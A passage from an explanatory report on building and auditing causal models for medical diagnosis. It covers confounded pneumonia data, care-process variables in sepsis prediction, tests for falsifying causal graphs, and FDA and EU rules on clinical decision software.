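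The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The networks had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too. The researchers knew ways to correct that error, but they could not inspect the networks for similar ones, such as an error that might arise if pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment. They therefore chose logistic regression, in which anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it. The researchers caught the problem before using the models on patients.

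Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the 14,199 records. It adds up a separate risk curve for each variable and a few for pairs of variables. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

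They suggest deleting a curve that shows asthma lowering the risk, or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Either would be safer than leaving the curve alone, but the records include too few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care to show how much to raise the risk. Deleting the curve treats a patient with asthma as an average patient, which may still underestimate the risk.

The usual explanation is also less certain than many retellings suggest. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the case, doctors thought that asthma patients "probably" went straight to hospital or intensive care. They also thought that people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. At a new hospital, patients would still seek help early, but they would benefit from a fast route to intensive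 care only if that hospital provided one.

Asthma belongs in the first row of the table because it plausibly makes pneumonia more dangerous. Before approving the link between a cause and an outcome, though, the reviewer also has to ask what staff do for patients who have the cause. Even age raises this question. In the newer model, the risk of death jumped at about 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that changes in activity and health insurance at retirement might explain the first jump, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. The second jump could also be an artefact of the model.

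### Effects of disease and how staff record them

Diagnosis relies mainly on the effects of disease. These can still work well when the disease becomes more or less common, as in the earlier example of a bad winter. But the probability table for a finding such as CRP has to change if the illness itself changes, or if more patients have taken antibiotics before they arrive.

Recording habits can also change what a finding means. In the pneumonia data, a zero could stand for a normal value or for one that nobody had recorded. Heart rate was coded as zero for 91% of patients, and the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. For blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, a zero lowered the predicted risk of death. Caruana and colleagues take this to mean that doctors seldom ordered the test for patients who looked well. The variable therefore partly reflected doctors' first impressions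 as well as kidney function. In a hospital that tests everyone, a missing result would no longer indicate a lower risk.

A change of software can have similar effects. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes a study in which Nestor and colleagues trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. In 2008 the hospital changed its clinical information system, and models that used the raw entries became much less accurate. Models stayed surprisingly accurate when experts had first grouped the different entries for the same bodily measurement. This favours defining a single variable, such as "heart rate", and listing the codes that currently record it, over treating each code as a separate variable.

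Mistakes in selecting patients can matter as much as mistakes in the patients' clinical findings. In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (2011), Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues compared a simple automated analysis of pneumonia records with a carefully checked version. The two broadly agreed, but errors in a minority of cases changed the death rate substantially. Narrowing the group of patients improved the result, though Hripcsak and colleagues warn that a much narrower group could have its own biases.

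### Test orders that predict better than results

The clearest evidence on care-process variables comes from Agniel, Kohane and Weber, in *Biases in electronic health record data* (2018). They studied how 272 common laboratory tests predicted three-year survival in all 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals over a year. For 233 of the tests, whether the test was ordered was associated with survival, regardless of its result. They could compare timing with results for 174 tests, and for 118 of these, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result.

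The time of a test can be informative because of hospital routine. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024), a review, describes how staff usually collect blood and urine early in the morning so that results are ready for ward rounds three or four hours later. A test at another hour often means that staff were worried about the patient. A normal result from an urgent test at 3 a.m. can therefore be a worse sign than a slightly abnormal one from the morning round.

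Hospital testing habits can also create patterns that look biological. Researchers once attributed a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients to the body clock. Later work showed that at least part of the rhythm arose because staff tested sicker patients more often. An algorithm that learns causal links from such records could draw an arrow from time of day to blood sugar, and a clinician who knows about the body clock might well approve it.

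The amount of data in a patient's record is itself a sign of illness. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Patients with severe, life-threatening disease (class 4 on a standard scale) had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients (class 1), and medication orders on nearly seven times as many. Researchers who keep only patients with plenty of data will therefore select sicker people, which can create false links between diseases.

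The missing entries in the lung cancer audit carried a similar signal. None of these studies tested a model at a hospital with different practices, so they show how strong the signal is but not how quickly it fades. A policy change could remove it overnight. For example, if doctors order a lactate test only when they suspect sepsis, the order is strong evidence of sepsis, but it becomes useless once the hospital adds lactate to every routine blood test.

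### A sepsis model scored before and after treatment

Care-process variables are especially misleading in a model meant to warn staff before they act. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied the Epic Sepsis Model, built by a major supplier of hospital record software and used in many American hospitals. They examined about 77,000 admissions at the University of Michigan, and patients developed sepsis in roughly 5% of them. The model updates its score throughout a patient's stay, so they could test it at different stages.

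| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All scores from the whole stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before staff ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Only those before any sign that staff had begun to act | 0.47 |

Before any sign that clinicians had acted (antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test), the model was no better than guessing at predicting who would develop sepsis.

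Some fall in the AUC was inevitable, since any illness is easier to detect once it is advanced. But a fall to chance suggests that the model relied heavily on evidence that clinicians already suspected sepsis, so its high scores could be correct without giving them any new information. These results come from one hospital and an earlier version of the model, which Epic has since revised.

A variable can be acceptable in one system and useless in another. A blood culture order is a reasonable input for forecasting how many intensive-care beds a hospital will need tomorrow. It should not be an input to an early warning system, because the warning has to come before the order.

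### Markers of hospital and social position

A model can also predict a disease by recognising where the patient is. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a neural network on X-rays from two American institutions. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Scoring each X-ray only by its institution's average pneumonia rate produced an AUC of 0.86.

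A network could identify the institution that almost every X-ray came from using the image alone. The pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.82 at a third. It may have used the institution as a clue, which was available and very informative but would be worthless at a hospital the network had never seen. The drop does not prove this, since the patients and equipment also differed.

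A hospital code in an explicit graph would be easy to find and remove. Other information that can reveal the hospital, such as scanner type, laboratory units and local abbreviations, is harder to remove. A clinician who approves "X-ray appearance" as an effect of pneumonia has not necessarily approved every feature of the image, such as those produced by the scanner.

A variable affected by social position can cause harm even when the hospital stays the same. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. It used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white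 patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm could predict cost accurately and still be unfair, because cost was the wrong outcome to predict. Race was a faulty input in the kidney equations, but here even perfect inputs would not have fixed the problem. A reviewer therefore has to check the outcome a graph predicts as well as its inputs.

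### Using clinicians' disagreement as a warning

A doctor noticed the asthma problem because the rule was readable and surprising. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2020), in *Expert-augmented machine learning*, turned this kind of check into a procedure. They derived 126 rules for predicting death in hospital from intensive-care records, each describing a group of patients. Fifteen clinicians then judged whether each group had a higher or lower risk than patients in general, without relying on the model's answer.

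The researchers ranked the rules by the clinicians' judgments and again by actual death rates, then looked for large differences. If clinicians ranked a rule 10th most dangerous out of 126 but it came 100th by death rate, the 90-place gap would be a reason to investigate. The clinicians may be mistaken, the data may be faulty, or treatment may be hiding a real danger. This comparison would probably have flagged the asthma rule.

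Clinicians' judgments matched the data on most rules. Among the rules with the greatest mismatch, the researchers found one miscoded variable and one hidden common cause that distorted the apparent risk. Removing the rules with a strong mismatch improved predictions for new patients and let the researchers train the model on fewer cases.

This is useful evidence for combining clinicians' knowledge with learned rules, and each clinician judged only 126 short descriptions instead of drawing a whole graph. But deleting every disputed rule would also delete any true finding that contradicts medical opinion. The procedure also can't find errors that appear in both clinicians' judgments and the records, such as the low recorded rate of pneumonia in patients without a fever. It works best for deciding which links to investigate first.

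### The argument that causal variables survive a move

A more ambitious proposal is to build models only from causes. Mesinovic and colleagues argue that medical AI fails in new hospitals partly because it learns associations instead of mechanisms, and that causal models should hold up better. Nastl and Hardt set out the theory behind this hope, which rests on four premises:

1. The outcome results from its direct causes plus chance.
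2. The causes produce the outcome in the same way in every hospital.
3. The model includes all the direct causes.
4. Hospitals differ only in the values of the other variables, although those differences can be as large as you like.

If all four hold, the causal model has the smallest worst-case error:

causal model = the model f that minimises [ max over hospitals h of the average error of f in h ]

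Each premise can fail in practice. Intensive care was a direct cause of survival in the pneumonia records, so a model that included asthma but left out intensive care broke the third premise. A new treatment breaks the second premise because the same infection then kills fewer people. Nastl and Hardt give an example from education, where smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California. A more dangerous strain of a virus breaks the fourth premise if nobody records the strain, because the strain directly changes the death rate.

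Even when the premises hold, the conclusion is only about the worst case. Imagine one model that uses only causes of sepsis and another that also uses lactate orders. These invented figures give the share of patients each would classify correctly:

| Hospital | Causes only | Causes and lactate orders |
|---|---|---|
| Where the models were built | 75% | 85% |
| One with similar habits | 75% | 81% |
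| One that tests everybody's lactate | 75% | 62% |

The causal model has higher worst-case accuracy (75% against 62%), but it is less accurate in two of the three hospitals. A health system that expects only small differences between hospitals would lose accuracy by choosing it. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal variables alone gave the most accurate predictions in a new setting only when the shift from the original setting was strong.

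### A test on 16 prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt then tested the idea on 16 real datasets, about half of them on health. They used published research and advice from a medical practitioner to sort the variables. "Causal" variables almost certainly influence the outcome and are hard to explain as results of it. "Arguably causal" variables include these and others that plausibly influence the outcome, even if the outcome might also influence them. For diabetes, they classed former smoking as causal, obesity as arguably causal and heart disease as an effect.

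Standard models were trained on some groups of people and tested on another. The diabetes models were tested on a different racial group, the hypertension models on people who were overweight or obese, and the hospital mortality models on patients insured by Medicare, the American public scheme mainly for older people.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every variable were at least as accurate, within the margin of error, as those restricted to causal variables, in both the original groups and the new ones. The arguably causal variables also did at least as well as the strictly causal ones. The causal models lost at least as much accuracy as the others when moved to the new groups, except in predicting hospital mortality, where the causal model lost less because it predicted the most common outcome for everyone.

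Variables caused by the outcome were usable in five tasks. Alone, they predicted little, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new group. But adding them to the causal variables improved accuracy in the new group in all five tasks. Doctors use most symptoms this way, in combination with other findings.

Learning the graphs from data did not make the causal approach succeed. The PC algorithm found any direct causes of the outcome in only 4 of 14 tasks, and FCI in 1 of 14. When the outcome was unemployment, PC listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause, although it is more plausibly a result. Methods that look for relationships common to several settings did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal variables.

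These results are strong evidence against discarding useful predictors just because they are not causes, but weaker evidence about causal knowledge in general, partly because the strict lists were so short.

| Task | All variables | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Hypertension | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Hospital readmission | 46 | 42 | 5 |
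| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

The five causal variables in the last row are age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, and nobody would expect them to predict death in intensive care well. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the causal models essentially predicted the most common outcome for everybody. The arguably causal lists give a fairer comparison. In 15 tasks, models using those lists lost about as much accuracy outside the original data as models using all the variables. In the sepsis task, though, the arguably causal list differed from the full list by only one variable.

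The causal lists also mixed biology with social position. Nastl and Hardt counted ethnicity as a cause of death in hospital, citing research that attributes ethnic differences in these deaths partly to the care patients receive. That link would weaken if care became more equal, so it has the same fault as the asthma link. The three medical shifts described above were between groups of patients, not between hospitals with different rules for ordering tests, so they provide little evidence about whether test orders still predict outcomes when those rules change.

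Nastl and Hardt say causal methods might help in the pneumonia study and at the hospital that changed its information system. They also suggest why using every variable often works. If a new setting has the same kinds of patients in different proportions, and patients with identical records have the same risk in both settings, then the best predictor in the original setting is also the best in the new one, whether or not its variables are causes.

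### Hidden causes as an explanation

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation, which is hidden common causes. Suppose that frailty makes pneumonia patients both less active and more likely to die, but no hospital records it. If one hospital has many more frail patients, the link between activity and death will differ there, even if activity does affect survival. In one simulation, the outcome rose with a predictor within every setting but fell with it in a model fitted to all the settings together.

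A variable that is not a cause can reduce this error if it provides information about the hidden one. Living in a nursing home may not itself make pneumonia fatal, but it is a clue to frailty. Under certain assumptions about how the hidden cause acts, Reddy and colleagues prove that the information a prediction carries about the outcome is:

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ)

Here Y is the outcome, Ŷ the prediction, φ(X) the model's summary of the patient's variables, and E the setting. The first term on the right measures how much the summary reveals about the outcome within each setting. The second measures what is lost when the model turns the summary into a prediction. Under this formula, a model does not score better merely because it uses only relationships that are identical everywhere. A hospital should therefore expect to estimate some links from its own patients.

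*When Shifts Happen*, the team's 2026 conference presentation, gives accuracy in new settings for several kinds of model:

| Method | Causal variables | Arguably causal | All variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Neural network trained to protect the worst-off group | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, a causal method | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

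The strictly causal variables again did worst with every method. Most of the gain over that strict list came from adding plausible causes it had left out. The two neural networks did slightly better with the arguably causal variables than with all variables, so using every variable is not always best. For a hospital, this supports using a broad list of clinically sensible variables rather than a very short list or an unrestricted one.

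A variable that stands in for a hidden cause can stop working. Nursing-home residence is a good clue to frailty only while frail people live in nursing homes, and race was always a poor stand-in for muscle mass. Measuring the hidden cause directly is safer when a hospital can do it.

Salaudeen (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, questions whether common benchmarks can reveal the benefit of causal models. A suitable benchmark needs a misleading link that reverses or becomes much weaker in the new setting. If the link changes only a little, a model that relies on it will still outperform a causal model. By this standard, moving a diabetes model between groups in the same survey may be too weak a test.

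Hospitals create stronger tests whenever they change their own rules. A hospital that starts measuring lactate in every patient, or stops sending all asthmatic pneumonia patients to intensive care, breaks a link in its old records. Researchers could train models on records from before such a change and compare them on patients treated afterwards.

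## How hand-built and learned graphs are audited

A change in a hospital's rules can expose a bad link only once the graph is in use, so auditors try to find bad links earlier. For a hand-built graph, they mostly check the experts' reasoning. For a learned graph, they check how much the links depend on quirks of the data. They can also test either kind of graph against patient records.

### Checking the experts' work

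An independent clinical review is most useful if the reviewers commit themselves before they see the arrows:

1. The builders give the reviewers the list of variables, with the codes, units and time limits behind each, but no arrows.
2. Each reviewer works alone, naming the direct causes of every variable and any important variable that is missing.
3. An auditor compares the answers with the graph and lists every difference, including arrows that only the reviewers drew.
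4. The builders and reviewers discuss the differences, and someone records each decision and the reason for it.

Reviewers who see the finished graph first tend to overlook what it leaves out, as the outside reviewers of the spinal network did with nerve root conditions. They would have had a better chance of noticing the omission if they had written their own list first. Writing a list would not correct a belief that a whole profession shares, such as the cardiologists' belief about extra heartbeats.

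Auditors can also compare the graph with an established network from the same field, but *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) points out that many fields have none.

For every link, builders should also record the study, guideline or named expert behind it, the kind of patients it concerns, and the date. The auditor then checks whether each source supports a direct effect. A study showing that pneumonia patients often receive oxygen, for example, doesn't justify a direct arrow between the two. Builders should also give a written reason for leaving out a link, at least where a reviewer expected one. Citations make links easier to dispute, but a cited link can still be wrong. In the 1980s, for example, a builder could have cited many papers linking extra heartbeats to sudden death.

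### Trying cases and varying the numbers

In a case walk-through, a clinician enters a patient's findings one at a time and, before seeing each result, writes down how the probabilities should change. In the earlier pneumonia example, the clinician would expect a high ESR to add little after a high CRP, so a jump from 31% to 64% would reveal the missing link between the two tests.

The cases should include patients with two diseases, patients with missing results, and patients who lack a classic sign of their disease, since these cases expose false zeros. A walk-through misses any combination that nobody thought to enter. It also can't detect a reversed arrow if the probabilities are right.

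Sensitivity analysis shows which of a graph's probabilities matter to a decision. Suppose doctors give antibiotics when the probability of pneumonia is above 20%, and the graph gives a patient with a high CRP a 31% probability of pneumonia. The auditor changes the graph's probabilities one at a time until the decision changes.

| Probability | Value in the network | Decision changes if the true value is |
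|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia before any test | 10% | Below 5.9% |
| High CRP in patients with pneumonia | 80% | Below 45% |
| High CRP in patients without pneumonia | 20% | Above 36% |

The first number deserves the most attention here, because a clinic with healthier patients could easily have a pneumonia rate of 5%.

Changing one number at a time can make a decision seem more robust than it is. If the true values were 8%, 70% and 30%, no single difference would change the decision, but together they would change it by lowering the probability to 17%. Auditors therefore also need to vary several numbers at once. Varying numbers will not uncover a missing link, but an auditor can add a disputed link and repeat the calculation.

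### Testing a missing link on patient records

Every missing link implies an independence that an auditor can test. The dagitty package for the statistics program R lists these independences and tests them on a dataset.

Suppose a graph has arrows from infection severity to CRP and to temperature, but no link between CRP and temperature. The graph implies that CRP and temperature are unrelated among patients with equally severe infections, which can be tested against data. In an invented dataset, the correlation is 0.38 between CRP and temperature, 0.6 between CRP and severity, and 0.5 between temperature and severity.

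1. Calculate the partial correlation, which is the correlation between CRP and temperature that remains after allowing for severity:

   r = (0.38 − 0.6 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.5²)) = 0.12

2. Convert it to Fisher's z, which takes account of the number of patients (N) and the number of variables held fixed (k, here 1):

   z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) × √(N − k − 3)

3. Reject the independence if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. This cut-off gives a 5% chance of rejecting a true independence.

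| Patients | z when r = 0.12 | Result | Smallest r that would be rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.05 | Passes | 0.22 |
| 800 | 3.40 | Rejected | 0.07 |
| 80,000 | 34.1 | Rejected | 0.007 |

An independence test's ability to catch an error in a graph depends on the number of patients. If the graph implies a partial correlation of zero but the true value is 0.12, a study of 800 patients will usually detect the error, while a study of 80 will miss it about four times out of five. A pass in a small study is therefore weak evidence for the graph. With 80,000 patients, the test will reject independences over correlations too small to affect anybody's care, so an audit report should give the size of each correlation as well as the test result.

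Rejecting independence does not prove that the graph is missing a link. If the records grade severity only as mild, moderate or severe, patients within a grade still differ, and the sicker ones will tend to have both a higher CRP and a higher temperature, so the correct graph would fail the test. A drug that lowers both measurements could also cause a rejection if the graph omits it. If a link is missing, the test doesn't show which way its arrow should point, and no independence test can distinguish Markov equivalent graphs.

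The test can also miss a real link, even in a large dataset, because a partial correlation measures only straight-line relationships. If patients with a very high CRP tend to have unusually high or low temperatures, the two groups could cancel out and leave a partial correlation near zero.

A denser graph has fewer testable implications. Twelve variables form 66 pairs, so a graph with 30 links leaves 36 pairs to test, while a graph with all 66 links leaves none and can never fail. Tennant and colleagues recommended keeping doubtful arrows, which is often the cautious choice, but this makes a graph harder to refute, so the number of failed tests means little without the total number of tests.

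### Comparing a graph with shuffled copies

Even a perfect graph should fail about two of 36 independence tests by chance if the error rate is 5%. Real error rates can be higher, because no general-purpose independence test keeps to 5% for every kind of data. Eulig and colleagues measured failures for three graphs they had good reason to think were roughly right.

| Data | Variables | Implied independences that failed |
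|---|---|---|
| Proteins in human immune cells | 11 | 8% |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 6 | 50% |
| Delays in cloud software | 39 | 22% |

An auditor who insisted on a failure rate of 5% would have rejected all three. Eulig and colleagues propose comparing the graph with shuffled copies of itself instead:

1. Count how many of the graph's implied independences fail.
2. Keep the arrows where they are but shuffle the names of the variables, so that CRP might take the place of age. The shuffled graph makes just as many claims and they are just as hard to test.
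3. Count the failures for the shuffled graph, and repeat with many more shuffles.
4. Work out what share of the shuffled graphs had no more failures than the original. If it is above 5%, the test has falsified the graph, meaning that the expert's placing of the variables fits the data no better than chance.

Suppose 8 of a graph's 36 claims fail. The graph passes if only 4 of 1,000 shuffled graphs (0.4%) do as well, but it fails if 200 (20%) do.

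The auditor first has to check that the graph is distinctive enough to test. The graph of severity, CRP and temperature is not. Its three names can be arranged in six ways, and two of these put severity in the middle, so a third of the shuffled graphs have the same testable implication as the original. At least a third will therefore fit any data as well as the original does.

All three graphs in the table passed at the 5% level. In simulations on the same three datasets, a graph from an expert who knew every link among 80% of the variables and guessed the rest typically failed. So did a graph whose errors (added, missing and reversed links) numbered at least half its true links. Beating chance therefore usually takes substantial knowledge, but a graph with fewer errors can pass. The test would probably not detect a single dangerous link in a large, mostly correct graph.

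The test is less informative for learned graphs. An algorithm such as PC has already used many of the same independences to choose its links, so they aren't new evidence for the graph. Eulig and colleagues applied the test to three algorithms that don't rely on independence tests alone. On the protein data, the graphs from two of them were no better than chance.

Auditors can sometimes test a graph more strictly by using a rare event with a known cause. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026) reports that its new test of this kind rejected a graph of cloud software for several faults, even though the graph seemed to fit ordinary data better than chance. A medical equivalent might be an accidental overdose, which should disturb the variables that the drug affects and leave the others unchanged. Hospitals rarely have many such events, and each one tests only the part of the graph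 around it.

### Checking a learned graph

A learned link may depend on a few unusual patients. To check, an auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the records, allowing the same patient to appear more than once, and reruns the algorithm on it. A link that appears in 95 of 100 repetitions is more trustworthy than one that appears in 40. The auditor should count the two directions separately, since a link that appears in every graph may point one way in half of them and the other way in the rest.

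The auditor should also shuffle the column order before each run, because in some programs that order alone could give an arrow the same direction in all 100 graphs.

Running several different algorithms shows whether a link depends on one method. But a link that is stable across samples and algorithms may still not be causal. Unrecorded frailty would link pneumonia and falls in nearly every sample and with many algorithms, and asthma's apparent protective effect would be just as stable.

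Auditors can check a graph for impossible time order relatively quickly. They date each variable and look for any arrow or chain of arrows that runs from a later event to an earlier one. However, hospitals record when staff entered something, and not always when it happened. If a patient receives antibiotics for pneumonia on Monday but the diagnosis code is dated Friday, an auditor relying on the recorded dates would reject the correct arrow from pneumonia to antibiotics. The check also can't catch a false link that runs forward in time.

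Before running the algorithm, clinicians can list some links they are sure exist and some they are sure do not, and withhold both lists from the algorithm as controls. Suppose the algorithm finds 16 of 20 true links and draws none of 20 false ones. This is encouraging, but an algorithm that wrongly draws 14% of false links would still draw none in a set of 20 about one time in 20.

The choice of controls matters more than their number. Well-known links are usually strong and easy to find, so getting them right is little evidence that a graph also gets weaker ones right. The false links used as controls should be ones that the records seem to support. For example, an arrow from taking placebo capsules to surviving is a much better control than one from blood group to day of admission.

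Finally, the auditor tests the finished model's predictions on patients from another hospital, and separately learns a new graph from their records to see which links reappear. A link may be missing because the hospitals differ in their habits or mix of patients, or because the new sample is too small to detect it. Even if a link reappears, that may only show that both hospitals work the same way. The asthma pattern appeared even in records from 78 hospitals, so the most useful second site is one with different rules for testing and treatment.

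### Learning again with fewer variables

Resampling changes the patients but keeps the same variables. Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Compatibility*, argue that a causal algorithm should also give consistent answers when some variables are removed.

Suppose an algorithm learns the chain pneumonia → breathlessness → oxygen. If the auditor removes the breathlessness column and runs it again, it should now draw an arrow from pneumonia to oxygen, because the effect still exists and nothing recorded lies between them. If it reverses the arrow or draws none, at least one of the two graphs is wrong. The auditor repeats this with many subsets of the variables and calculates an average:

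incompatibility = average number of differences between the graph expected for a subset and the graph learned from it

A score of zero means the algorithm's outputs never contradicted each other. Faller and colleagues also devised a score that counts how often different subsets give conflicting estimates of how much one variable changes another.

The researchers tested the second score on 100 simulated datasets that suited their chosen algorithm. Even on these, the algorithm's results often contradicted one another. Graphs with worse scores tended to contain more errors, with a correlation of 0.52 after adjusting for how densely linked the true graph was. When the researchers used the score to choose between two settings of the algorithm, they chose the better one for 68% of the datasets and the worse one for 28%, with ties in the rest. The score is therefore useful when the true graph is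 unknown, but it can't be relied on to identify the better setting.

An algorithm can score well without producing a good graph. If it sorted the variables by a fixed rule and linked every pair, it would be perfectly consistent, but a doctor would learn nothing from its graph. An algorithm can also score badly when its graph of the full set of variables is right, because it may be wrong about a subset. Faller and colleagues therefore treat the score as a test of the algorithm, not of one particular graph, and they give no pass mark. The method also doesn't transfer directly to a hand-built graph, because there is no algorithm to rerun. A hospital could ask a panel to redraw the graph with some variables left out, but the panel would remember its earlier answers.

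### Why an edited graph is a new model

When an audit finds a missing link, the builder has to add the arrow and estimate new probabilities for the variable it points to. In the earlier pneumonia network, the probability table for fever had two rows. Adding an arrow from CRP to fever increases that to four.

| Patients | Fever rate before the edit | Fever rate after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, high CRP | 75% | 80% |
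| Pneumonia, low CRP | 75% | 55% |
| No pneumonia, high CRP | 25% | 60% |
| No pneumonia, low CRP | 25% | 16% |

With the new numbers, a patient with a high CRP and a fever has a 37% probability of pneumonia. If the builder adds the arrow but copies the old rates into the new rows, the diagram looks correct but the probability stays at 57%, which is wrong.

Removing a link or variable also requires re-estimating the model, which can bring the error back. Suppose a hospital deletes asthma from its pneumonia model because asthma misleadingly looks protective. If the records also show who uses an inhaler, the re-estimated model may make inhalers look protective instead.

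Forcing a correction in a learned graph can change other links when the algorithm runs again. This may improve those links if the correction is right, but Hiremath and colleagues warn that errors can spread if it is wrong.

After an edit, auditors should repeat the case walk-throughs and sensitivity analysis, list the independences the new graph implies, and test its predictions on new patients. They need new patients because the 800 whose data revealed the link between CRP and temperature will fit a graph that includes it. The hospital should also keep the old version and run both on the same patients to see whose diagnosis changed.

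### The FDA's conditions for decision support

In the United States, diagnostic software can be a medical device, which brings it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains which programs are exempt. To escape device regulation, software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
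2. It works with medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines and published studies.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A network that used symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results to list possible diagnoses for a doctor to review could be exempt from regulation as a device. A network that raised an alarm for sepsis would be a device, because the doctor would have too little time to review its reasoning. Adding hourly heart rates to detect a worsening patient could also turn an exempt program into a device, because the guidance treats them as a pattern, whereas it treats a single blood pressure reading as medical information.

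For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers give users:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how it was built, for example by an expert panel or machine learning, and the data behind it
- the results of studies that tested it, including groups of patients for whom it is untested or unreliable
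- the facts about the individual patient that matter to the recommendation, including missing or unexpected values

One of the guidance's examples, a program that suggests what to do after a mammogram, fails this condition despite having 100,000 training cases from ten sites. Its makers don't adequately disclose the inputs, show that the development and test data were separate, or identify the variables that most influenced the advice.

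An explicit graph could make several of these disclosures easier. But the FDA does not ask developers to supply one or to test its arrows, and it does not favour links drawn from expert knowledge over links learned from data. An exempt program could therefore be clearly explained even though its graph is wrong.

### European rules on oversight and documentation

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both hand-built and learned graphs. *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (European Commission, 2025) classifies early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI because they draw conclusions from knowledge that specialists encoded. Simple software that only carries out rules written by people is excluded, so a basic alert may not be covered. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle a disputed case.

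The Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside assessor. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed those duties for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028, so in 2026 they do not yet bind makers of diagnostic networks. EU medical device law applies in the meantime.

Article 14 of the Act, which the 2026 amendment left unchanged, requires makers to design high-risk systems for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. Makers must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions.

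Makers must also keep technical documentation that lets authorities check whether the system complies. Annex IV of the Act requires it to include the system's logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, the data used, the test results, and changes made over the system's life. The person responsible must sign and date the test reports. A written source for each link in the graph and a log of edits would supply much of this documentation. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

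The Act's quality standards cover the training, validation and test data if a system is trained on data, but only the test data if it isn't. A network whose links and probabilities all came from experts would therefore face fewer data checks than a learned one. A hand-drawn graph with probabilities estimated from patient records would probably count as trained. The data standards do not cover the quality of an expert's beliefs, so the documentation and tests have to expose any mistakes.

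Editing a graph can also have legal consequences. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendment, the high-risk rules generally apply to a system on the market before August 2028 only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A maker might therefore hesitate to correct an old graph, since a large enough correction would bring the whole system under the high-risk rules.

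These duties, in their present form, may never apply to medical devices. The Commission has proposed moving devices to another part of the Act. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then apply only if the Commission adopted a further act imposing them. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the EU.

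## Diagnostic accuracy and whether clinicians catch a faulty model

American and European rules both rely on health professionals to notice when diagnostic software is wrong. How much harm they fail to prevent depends on how often the software is wrong and how often they notice. Researchers mostly measure the software's error rate on written cases with known answers.

### Ranking diseases by what they explain

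Most diagnostic networks rank diseases by probability. Richens, Lee and Johri (2020), in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, argue that this ranking can be wrong, because a patient may well have a disease that is not causing the symptoms. In their example, an elderly smoker has chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema is common among such patients, but angina explains the symptoms better.

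They propose a counterfactual ranking, based on what would have happened if something had been different. Their measure, expected disablement, is the number of symptoms that would disappear if a doctor could cure one disease and change nothing else:

expected disablement = sum over the patient's symptoms of P(symptom would be absent without the disease | findings)

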